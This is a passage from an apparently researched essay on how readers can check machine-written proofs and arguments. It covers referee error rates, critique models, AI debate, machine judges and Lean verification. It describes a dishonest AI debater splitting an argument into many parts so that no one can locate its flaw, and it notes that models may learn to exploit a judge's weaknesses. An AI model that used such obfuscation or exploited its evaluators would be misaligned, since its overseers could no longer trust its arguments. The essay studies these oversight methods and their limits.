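OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts within a day. That is about 2 per cent, but it isn't an error rate, because nobody can read that much mathematics in a day. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to read 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that pace, experts would need around 1,100 working days to read 722 manuscripts, even if they were as short as those solutions.

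### How far mathematicians disagree

Checking a proof also requires a standard for how much it may leave out. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short undergraduate calculus proof was valid, and about a quarter said it was.

The proof finds the integral of 1/x. The usual formula for integrating xᵏ doesn't work when k is −1, because it would require dividing by zero, so the proof takes the limit as k approaches −1. This assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. The assumption holds here, but it fails for some other functions, and the proof doesn't justify it.

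Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did. Most people who had accepted it didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection from other mathematicians. They seem to have thought that the proof didn't need to deal with the problem, rather than simply overlooking it.

Schmitt and colleagues found similar limits when several people graded the same machine-written solutions. In 144 comparisons between two graders, the scores matched 56 per cent of the time and were within one point 90 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a scale from 0 to 3, two people choosing scores at random would be within one point 62.5 per cent of the time.

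Graders agreed on whether the final result was correct in 94 per cent of comparisons, but on whether the solution contained incorrect logic in only 67 per cent. Two people who each marked the logic as incorrect at random 40 per cent of the time would agree in 52 per cent of cases. The 40 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.6's logical errors therefore depends quite heavily on who did the grading. Some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem cited in the solution exists, and so marked the solution wrong. The people who set the problems usually did the grading that counted, and they would make this mistake less often.

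First Proof's referees mostly agreed with one another, perhaps because they had written criteria and could ask each other mathematical questions. In one of the harder cases, a solution cited the literature for a fact that doesn't appear there. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution.

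### When a correct proof is a bad one

Some of First Proof's solutions fit Klowden and Tao's worry about correct proofs that teach the reader little. Referees judged two solutions to a problem about lattices essentially flawless, but one referee complained that the technical arguments in the first were so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. Another referee found that the second followed the human strategy with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The solutions to the geometry and topology problems that usually call for diagrams had none.

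In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences on 382 competition problems. To measure conciseness, they had a model shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the logic, then compared the lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Other language models judged which of two correct proofs relied less on heavy calculation and which was easier to follow.

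Most of these measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right. Petrov and colleagues compared only correct proofs, because they found that models that fail to solve a problem often write an elegant but wrong proof. The preferences mostly came from machine judges. A long proof isn't always worse, because a student may need the steps that an expert finds tedious.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. The proofs in the standard English translation average 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 702 for Claude Fable 5.1. About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 per cent in the human proofs, which rely more on earlier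 theorems. A reader of the machine proofs therefore has to remember fewer theorems but follow more steps.

Experts confirmed errors in 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, depending on the run. They read every proof that an automated check had flagged but only a sample of the others, so they may have missed some errors. The flawed proofs tended to be for propositions whose human proofs are also long, averaging 755 words. The automated check found no errors in the two newer models' proofs, but experts did not review those results. Euclid's propositions are also much easier for a model than First Proof's problems, since they were surely in its training data.

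### How many planted errors referees find

The best evidence on how well experts read scientific papers comes from studies in which journals deliberately put errors into manuscripts. These studies are old and used manuscripts written by people, but they show how much careful readers miss even when a flaw is in the text.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found.

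Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger trial at the same journal. They sent 607 reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Some reviewers had training after the first paper, either in person or from a self-teaching package. These are the average numbers of major errors they found:

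| | Major errors found, out of nine |
|---|---|
| First paper | 2.58 |
| Second paper | 2.71 |
| Third paper | 3.0 |

Training had only a small effect. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. For example, if doctors can predict which treatment the next patient will get, they may steer healthier patients towards the new drug, making it look better than it is. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't.

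The averages probably understate how many flaws reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. But many of the reviewers who were willing to let the papers through had missed a flaw that would undermine the results.

More reviewers help, though less than we might hope. If three reviewers each had an independent 29 per cent chance of finding any given major error, the chance that at least one would find it is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.71³). All three reviewers together would still miss about three of the nine major errors. In practice they would miss more, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

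All of these errors were in the text by design, so the studies don't measure how often reviewers catch problems that may leave no trace in the manuscript, such as invented data or a mistake in the analysis software.

### Machine-written papers under review

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether a machine-written paper could pass peer review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, which came up with ideas, wrote and ran the code for experiments, and wrote up the results. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

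The workshop accepted one of the three papers, with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks combine what they had learned in new ways didn't work as hoped, which suited the workshop's focus on disappointing results. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

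In its own review of the accepted paper, the team found that the paper credited a famous type of neural network to a 2016 textbook, although two researchers had introduced it in 1997. Anyone who knows the field can spot this error in the text. The team also found that some of the examples used to test the network had been in its training data, which a reader could discover only by examining the code or the data.

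An overlap like this can distort a result without making it look odd. Suppose a network has memorised its training examples and gets all of them right, but gets only 60 per cent of new examples right. If half of the test examples come from the training set, the network will score 80 per cent. A paper that reports this score can describe a sensible method, contain no arithmetic errors and draw a conclusion that follows from the score. Reviewers can ask whether the authors checked for overlap, but they need the data to find out whether there is any.

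Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had written those papers then assessed the two results and rejected both.

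Those authors had an advantage over ordinary referees because they had already worked on the same questions and could compare the answers with their own findings. They may also have been harder to please, since a different answer could look wrong to them only because they had chosen another approach. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at such research, but running the experiments was evidently not enough to produce results that people who knew the question would accept.

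## Tools that help a reader find flaws

Reviewers at a leading medical journal missed about six of the nine major errors in a test paper, so most readers could use help finding flaws. They can ask a language model to list a text's flaws, have two models argue about it, or ask a model to grade it. For proofs, a program such as Lean can check the steps. These tools save the reader some checking, but their output also needs to be checked, because it can be wrong or answer a slightly different question.

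### Critiques

The reader gives a model the text and gets back a list of possible flaws. This is useful when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. In one of First Proof's solutions, the two sides of an inequality scaled differently. Few people would have noticed this, but anyone who knows where to look can confirm it by adding up exponents.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. The critiques helped even when people had written the summaries to be misleading. The researchers also found signs that models can detect some flaws that their critiques leave out, so a short list of flaws is only weak evidence that a text is good.

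In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code, using programs into which people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

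Newer critics still raise many false alarms when their instructions push them to find errors. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, developed 12 prompts for finding errors in competition proofs. Used together, the prompts helped a fairly small open model find nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With only the strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", it found 108 of them. These counts are approximate because another model wrote the list of errors and the researchers checked only 15 entries. On correct proofs, however, the worst prompt raised a false alarm 37.3 per cent of the time.

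The share of a critic's flags that are false alarms depends on how many of the texts are flawed. Suppose a critic flags 80 per cent of flawed proofs and 37 per cent of correct ones. If 20 proofs out of 100 are flawed, it will flag 16 of them and about 30 correct ones, so roughly two flags in three are false alarms. If 50 are flawed, it will flag 40 of them and about 18 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in three is a false alarm. A critic's flags are therefore least reliable on texts by good authors, where a reader might most want a second opinion.

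Naik and colleagues also describe two ways models miss a flaw. A model may repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, or it may supply a missing justification itself and then approve the proof as if the author had included it. Human readers who are too charitable make the second mistake too. One of the 12 prompts uses this habit by telling the model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

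Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, used a related method to limit false alarms when GPT-5.6 Sol examined proofs from machine-learning papers. They told the model that every published proof has some imperfection, so finding one means nothing by itself. The model had to copy the faulty line word for word and try to write out the missing step. To claim that a theorem was false, it had to give a counterexample to the theorem itself, because an author can replace a faulty step. They also told it not to report its confidence, because they had found that its stated confidence carried no information.

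A reader can ask any chatbot to quote the line it objects to or give a counterexample, since a complaint that the argument "lacks rigour" gives the reader nothing to check. The reader can search the text for a quoted line in seconds and can often check a counterexample by calculation.

Critiques of philosophical arguments are harder to check. Seeing why the critique of premise 1 in the Aunt Dahlia argument fails takes about as much skill as judging the original argument.

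### Debate

In a debate, two models defend different answers to a question and attack each other's answer, and the reader picks a winner after reading the exchange. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the best-known positive result for debate. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could show them verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question and the possible answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Judges were also more accurate after debate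 than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

Comparison with the 60 per cent baseline overstates how useful debate would be to most readers, because those judges could not read the story, whereas someone reading a chatbot's argument has the whole text.

Arguments for opposing answers don't always help a reader who can't see the full story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments didn't make other people more accurate, but reading extracts that a person had selected from the story did. This suggests that some of the benefit in later experiments came from the quotations rather than the arguing.

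Results have been less encouraging in studies without hidden information. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, and a 2026 study found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

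Debate has shown some benefit on questions where people have their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debates than after consultancy, and were less likely to abandon a correct answer. The benefit was clearest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments are closer to an ordinary reader's situation. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a question about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three short rounds, and participants answered the same question before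 and after reading the debate:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence that debate helps than it appears. Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy would have risen from 41 to about 50 per cent even if the debate had just confused everyone into guessing. The number of correct answers from the 92 people rose from 38 to 53, which is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart, and the gap of about nine points between their final scores could be due to chance.

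Confidence was more informative. Among all participants who had read debates, 61 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 28 per cent of answers were that confident. Combining people's votes also helped. Groups that voted, with more weight for confident members, were right 65 per cent of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

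### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can only expose a flaw after finding it. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can divide an argument into so many parts that nobody can locate the mistake, even if both debaters know there is one. They found the problem in experiments with human debaters.

The problem affects debates about arguments too long for the judge to read. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Her opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute, and Alice breaks that one down further. They repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. If the whole argument is wrong, some part must be wrong, so Bob wins if he picks a false part at every stage.

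Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can discover that she is wrong without finding a factor. If N were prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1, and a computer can quickly find that the remainder is something else. But no one knows a practical way to factor such a number.

Alice argues that if N weren't prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. She divides the candidates into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he picks the right range by luck, Alice divides it into ten again. Each round removes about one digit, so Bob would have to guess correctly roughly 300 times in a row.

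In this example Bob could show the judge the remainder instead. The worrying cases are those where he has good reason to think the conclusion is false but no short way to demonstrate it. The judge can't solve the problem by accepting "there must be a mistake somewhere", because Bob could say that about any long argument, including a correct one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing Bob's task. Alice, now the prover, still divides the argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a part and claim that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

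With ten ranges and no idea where the factor is, Bob can say that each has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. We can picture Alice's challenge as a bet at those odds. If she bets that a range contains no factor, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

> 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average, Alice gains only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can always find suitable probabilities with not much more computing than Alice uses.

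The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, all true, and Bob gives each one a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Alice has little to object to, because each of Bob's numbers is nearly right, but together they imply that her argument probably contains a false step. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that a program works can be stable if it rests on a set of overlapping tests, but a long series of steps that must all be true usually isn't, and the method rejects such arguments even when they are correct.

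These are theorems about idealised debaters, and they assume that people answer the small final questions correctly. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

Readers can still borrow the idea of asking for probabilities. If a chatbot divides its case into 50 steps, the reader can ask how likely each step is to be wrong, and whether the conclusion would hold if two or three were wrong. It is also worth looking for a separate check on the conclusion, like Bob's remainder, before searching the steps for a mistake.

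### Machine judges

A machine judge takes a text, sometimes with instructions on how to mark it, and returns a score or a verdict. This can save more time than a critique, because the reader doesn't have to go through a list of objections. But a score alone gives the reader no way to notice the judge's mistakes.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on mathematics in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They had experts score 435 machine-written solutions to competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. Their best judge, ProofGrader, gave OpenAI's o3 a correct solution and a marking scheme, ran it five times on each machine-written solution, and took the middle score. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

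Ma and colleagues then examined 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had been off by two points or more. The judge gave some solutions too many marks because they followed the marking scheme's structure or used a sophisticated framework, such as a specially invented transformation, although their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as missing details. It was too harsh about as often, for example when it penalised one flaw twice or demanded reasons for trivial steps.

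A reader with a new proof usually has no marking scheme. When o3 had neither a marking scheme nor a correct solution, the average error of a single run rose from 0.96 to 1.68 points. It overscored weak proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points about 1.7 too many. A chatbot's approval is therefore least reliable when the proof is bad and the reader has nothing to compare it with.

Ma and colleagues also looked for signs that judges favour their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were on average 1.42 points too high for its own proofs and almost exactly right for o3's. The other two judges in the comparison also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.31 and 0.96 points, so the reason may be that those proofs looked better than they were, rather than favouritism. o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low.

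Newer judges are better, but their verdicts still depend on the prompt. Naik and colleagues tested six models on competition proofs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Averaged across three prompts, the models scored between 77 and 88 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step evaluation reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 per cent, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. A reader who asks a model "is this right?" and then tells it to "check every step ruthlessly" may get opposite verdicts on the same proof.

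Research proofs have no official marking schemes, so Huang and colleagues checked GPT-5.6 Sol against what reviewers had written about submissions that authors later withdrew from the 2026 ICLR conference. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13 as correct. The model scored the severity of each proof's worst problem from 0 to 10:

| | Flawed proofs | Control proofs |
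|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Severity of 5 or more | 12 of 17 | 2 of 13 |

The model gives a randomly chosen flawed proof a higher severity score than a randomly chosen control proof with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With only 30 proofs, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.65 and 0.95. Reviewers also overlook a lot, so some of the control proofs may have real flaws, in which case 0.81 understates the model's performance. But the flaws that reviewers noticed may have been the easier ones to find.

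Philosophical arguments have no correct solution to compare with, but researchers can train a judge on expert ratings. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described doing this with the LMCA ratings of critiques and a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The untrained model was far too generous, especially to other models' writing. These are the results for critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, from one of five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets:

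| | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above, before training | Scored 0.9 or above, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 model-written critiques | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| 42 human-written critiques | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The researchers offer two explanations for the difference between 29 and 10 per cent. One is that the untrained judge took surface cues in machine-written text, such as fluency and confidence, as signs of quality. The other is that the model-written critiques were unusually good at fooling judges, because the dataset's creators had used other machine judges to choose which ones to keep. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and it wasn't aimed at Qwen. Neither explanation accounts for why the judge was also bad at spotting worthless critiques by people, which it gave an average of 0.62.

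To test whether training had only taught the judge to distrust phrases that models often use, the researchers had both the trained and untrained judges rate reworded versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage, and neither judge's ratings changed much, so the improvement doesn't depend on exact wording. But a confident critique usually stays confident when reworded, and the researchers accept that the judge could be relying on cues that survive rewording. Translations into Mandarin gave less consistent results. The trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five tests, although longer training greatly improved the one case the researchers tried again.

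Claude Opus 4.8 was still a better judge than the trained model in the main tests. The researchers want to use judges like this to train models to write better arguments, but they expect those models to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

For everyday arguments, the human judgments used to test models are a doubtful standard. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on choosing the better of two arguments. The best model agreed moderately with human choices, with a kappa of 0.49. But each human choice came from a single crowdworker, so even perfect agreement would only show that a model could predict which argument a crowdworker would prefer.

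A reader who doesn't trust one verdict can ask for several. Asking the same model again helps a little, as it did with ProofGrader, but its answers tend to share mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from enlarging machine panels from three judges to seven. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, judges in the minority switched away from a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and from a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. Discussion helped in panels that mixed different models, where judges in the minority switched away from correct answers 11.1 per cent of the time and from wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time.

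Changing a model's instructions can also vary its verdicts. Naik and colleagues ran a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1 per cent and made some of them as accurate as much larger models.

### Formal verification

A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and previously checked results, and either accepts the proof or returns an error message. Prose doesn't affect the result, so the kernel rejects a purported proof of a false central claim even if the framework around it is sophisticated.

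This makes formal verification much more reliable than any of the other tools. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof, even if it is a thousand pages long. Lean lets authors leave a gap by writing "sorry" or add their own axioms, but it can also list everything a proof assumes.

The drawback is that formal proofs take longer to write, typically five to ten times as long as ordinary ones by Klowden and Tao's estimate. Language models are speeding up the translation into formal language, as the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release show. But the more of the translation a model does, the less likely it is that a person has thought about each line of the formal statement.

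Lean can't check whether that statement means what the informal one meant. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which a mathematician might state like this:

> If n is a natural number greater than 2, there are no natural numbers a, b and c such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Fermat's last theorem can be stated as "no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2". This wording assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, so a word-for-word translation is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could therefore produce a formally verified proof that appears to refute Fermat's last theorem. Every step would be correct, but the translated statement would lack the condition that a, b and c are greater than zero.

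Nobody would be fooled here, because the theorem is famous and mathematicians know it is true. The same slip in an unfamiliar theorem could easily go unnoticed, especially if it made the theorem easier to prove.

Some of Lean's other conventions can surprise readers. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Dividing a real number by zero gives zero. These rules are convenient and harmless to people who know them, but a formula copied from a paper may mean something different in Lean. A theorem can also have assumptions that nothing satisfies. If it begins "let n be a natural number greater than 3 and less than 4", Lean will accept a correct proof of any conclusion, because the assumptions contradict each other.

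Definitions need the same attention. A short theorem about a new kind of object may depend on several pages of definitions, and a mistake in one of them changes what the theorem means. Klowden and Tao mention that someone could in theory tamper with definitions in Mathlib, the large library that many Lean proofs rely on.

A reader can test a formal statement without following its proof. Trying small values such as 0 and 1 exposes the mistake in the Fermat example. The reader can check for contradictory assumptions by looking for an example that satisfies them all. The reader can also have someone else, or a different model, translate the statement back into English without seeing the original.

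Klowden and Tao add that only part of a mathematical text is deductive. Lean cannot check an author's remarks about why a method works or where else it might apply.

A proof checker can test much less of an argument outside mathematics. It could confirm that the three-line argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, but it couldn't settle whether the second premise is purely descriptive, which was the point in dispute.

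## What knowing the source adds to reading the text

After a reader has reconstructed an argument, tested its inference and checked its premises, learning that a language model wrote it matters only because the reader may have made a mistake. The reader therefore has to consider how often they accept bad arguments and how often the source produces them.

### When an argument screens off its author

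One piece of evidence screens off another when, once we know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. While it is running, the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. But someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 per cent, and finding out that it is night adds nothing:

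> P(slippery | sprinkler on, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler on) = 0.9

This works because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks truth and expert opinion are linked in a similar way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts believe the claims because they know the arguments. A listener therefore has reason to believe a surprising claim about rocks if it comes from a famous geologist, but little reason if it comes from a teenage delinquent. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, a listener who understands the arguments should find the two claims almost equally plausible.

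The listener has to be able to follow the argument, since otherwise they can't judge it. The argument also has to include everything that convinced the expert. If the geologist is relying partly on thirty years of looking at rocks, the facts have influenced his opinion in ways the written argument leaves out, so his opinion is still evidence after the listener has read the argument.

Yudkowsky accepts that some reliance on authority is unavoidable. Good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and judging the strength of a step in an argument can take experience that the reader lacks. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that it was wrong.

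One early commenter objected that people rarely give complete technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the stated arguments are often a small part of what convinced the author. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually defer too much to authority. A commenter 17 years later described the opposite mistake. In this commenter's experience, popular cranks win debates because listeners wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments, and a partial check may miss the one flaw that matters.

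### What follows when readers make mistakes

Suppose a reader accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments they read and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. These rates are invented, but they are rather flattering. They amount to being right 75 per cent of the time on an even mix, compared with about 68 per cent for the experts whose accuracy we estimated earlier. If a share s of a source's arguments are sound, the probability that an accepted one is sound is:

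> P(sound | accepted) = 0.9 × s ÷ [0.9 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s)]

If 60 per cent of the source's arguments are sound, an argument the reader accepts has a probability of 0.54 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.77, of being sound. If 10 per cent are sound, the probability is 0.09 ÷ 0.45, or 0.20. The reader could react the same way to the same text in both cases, but in the second the source produces so many unsound arguments that they make up most of what the reader accepts.

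The source matters less to a better reader:

| Share of sound and unsound arguments that the reader accepts | Source with 60% sound | Source with 10% sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 0% | 1 | 1 |

Only for the reader in the last row does the argument completely screen off its source.

A probability of 0.20 is a reason to check the argument again, but the reader can't tell from it which step is wrong. If a second, equally accurate reader also accepts the argument, and their mistakes are independent, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.36. Rereading the argument alone helps less, because the reader is likely to miss the same flaw twice.

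The hard part is estimating s, the share of arguments that are sound. "A language model wrote it" could describe a small 2023 model's only attempt at a question or a current model's twentieth draft, which a philosopher selected and corrected. The share will differ between these cases, and between school algebra and metaphysics. A reader who assumes 10 per cent when the true figure is 60 will give an accepted argument a probability of 0.20 when it should be 0.77.

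### Evidence that the reader has to take on trust

Sources also matter when an argument relies on evidence the reader can't see. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model this by letting a report depend both on whether a claim is true and on whether the source is reliable. For a claim H and a report R:

> P(R | H) = P(R | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(R | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

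The same formula, with "not H" in place of H, gives the probability of the report if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader gets an email reporting that fifty experiments on a drug found no side effects, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the sender is reliable. To make the evidence as strong as possible, assume that a reliable sender would certainly send this report if the drug were safe and never send it otherwise. An unreliable sender would send it half the time, whether or not the drug was safe. The probability of getting the email is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the drug is safe, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it isn't. A reader who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the drug was safe should now think there is an 80 per cent chance.

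On these assumptions, no report from this sender could justify going above 80 per cent. Claiming five hundred experiments instead of fifty wouldn't help, because the remaining doubt is about the sender. The same limit applies to a chatbot that keeps adding impressive studies to an answer, until the reader looks some of them up.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason roughly like this. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug is safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about it either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10.

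Ratings were higher for the better source and for the stronger evidence. They were particularly high when strong evidence came from a reliable source, an interaction (p < 0.01) that the model predicts. The source had a larger effect than the evidence, but this may only mean that *Science* and a junk email differ more in reliability than fifty experiments and one differ in strength.

The students were right to consider the source because they couldn't inspect the experiments, much as Goldman's novice can't check an expert's esoteric statements. Source and content also combine by multiplication in the fallible-reader calculation, even though the whole argument is on the page. The source sets the starting odds, and the reader's acceptance multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25.

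### Expert authorship as evidence about evidence

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had earlier helped train GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works, explained why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes him. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and expertise, so it helps to have evidence about the quality of the evidence. He argues that if an expert human wrote a text, that is a reason to think its view is worth considering, and that this would be true even if a language model had produced identical words.

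People can use the author's identity to decide which texts to open. Screening off is no objection to this, because they haven't yet seen the argument. Many people already do this. Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says he has never knowingly finished an email that was signed by a human but written by AI.

Schwitzgebel also thinks the source affects how often a reader should stop to check details while reading, and how far they should let the author's phrasing and hidden assumptions influence their own thinking. A commenter described a related experience. Before AI, they assumed that a hard paragraph by a human author would eventually make sense and reward the effort, but they had no such confidence in a hard paragraph by Claude.

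Schwitzgebel argues that agreeing with every word of a machine's text, even after checking it, is very different from writing it. An approximate word is easy to accept once it is on the page, and experts choosing their own words respond to more than they are aware of. So a philosopher's approval doesn't give the text the same expertise as if the philosopher had written it.

The argument depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, which another commenter disputed. The claim is partly empirical, and whether it holds may vary by field and change with each new model. For philosophy journals, the best available figure is anecdotal. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher and editor Kenny Easwaran says that he has suspected about a dozen submissions of being substantially AI-written,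 and that only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He identified another only after it had been refereed. Daniel Greco, who also referees and edits, says he has not yet seen a good paper that looked AI-written. Both describe only papers they recognised, so if good machine-written papers are harder to recognise, the true share of good ones is higher than these experiences suggest.

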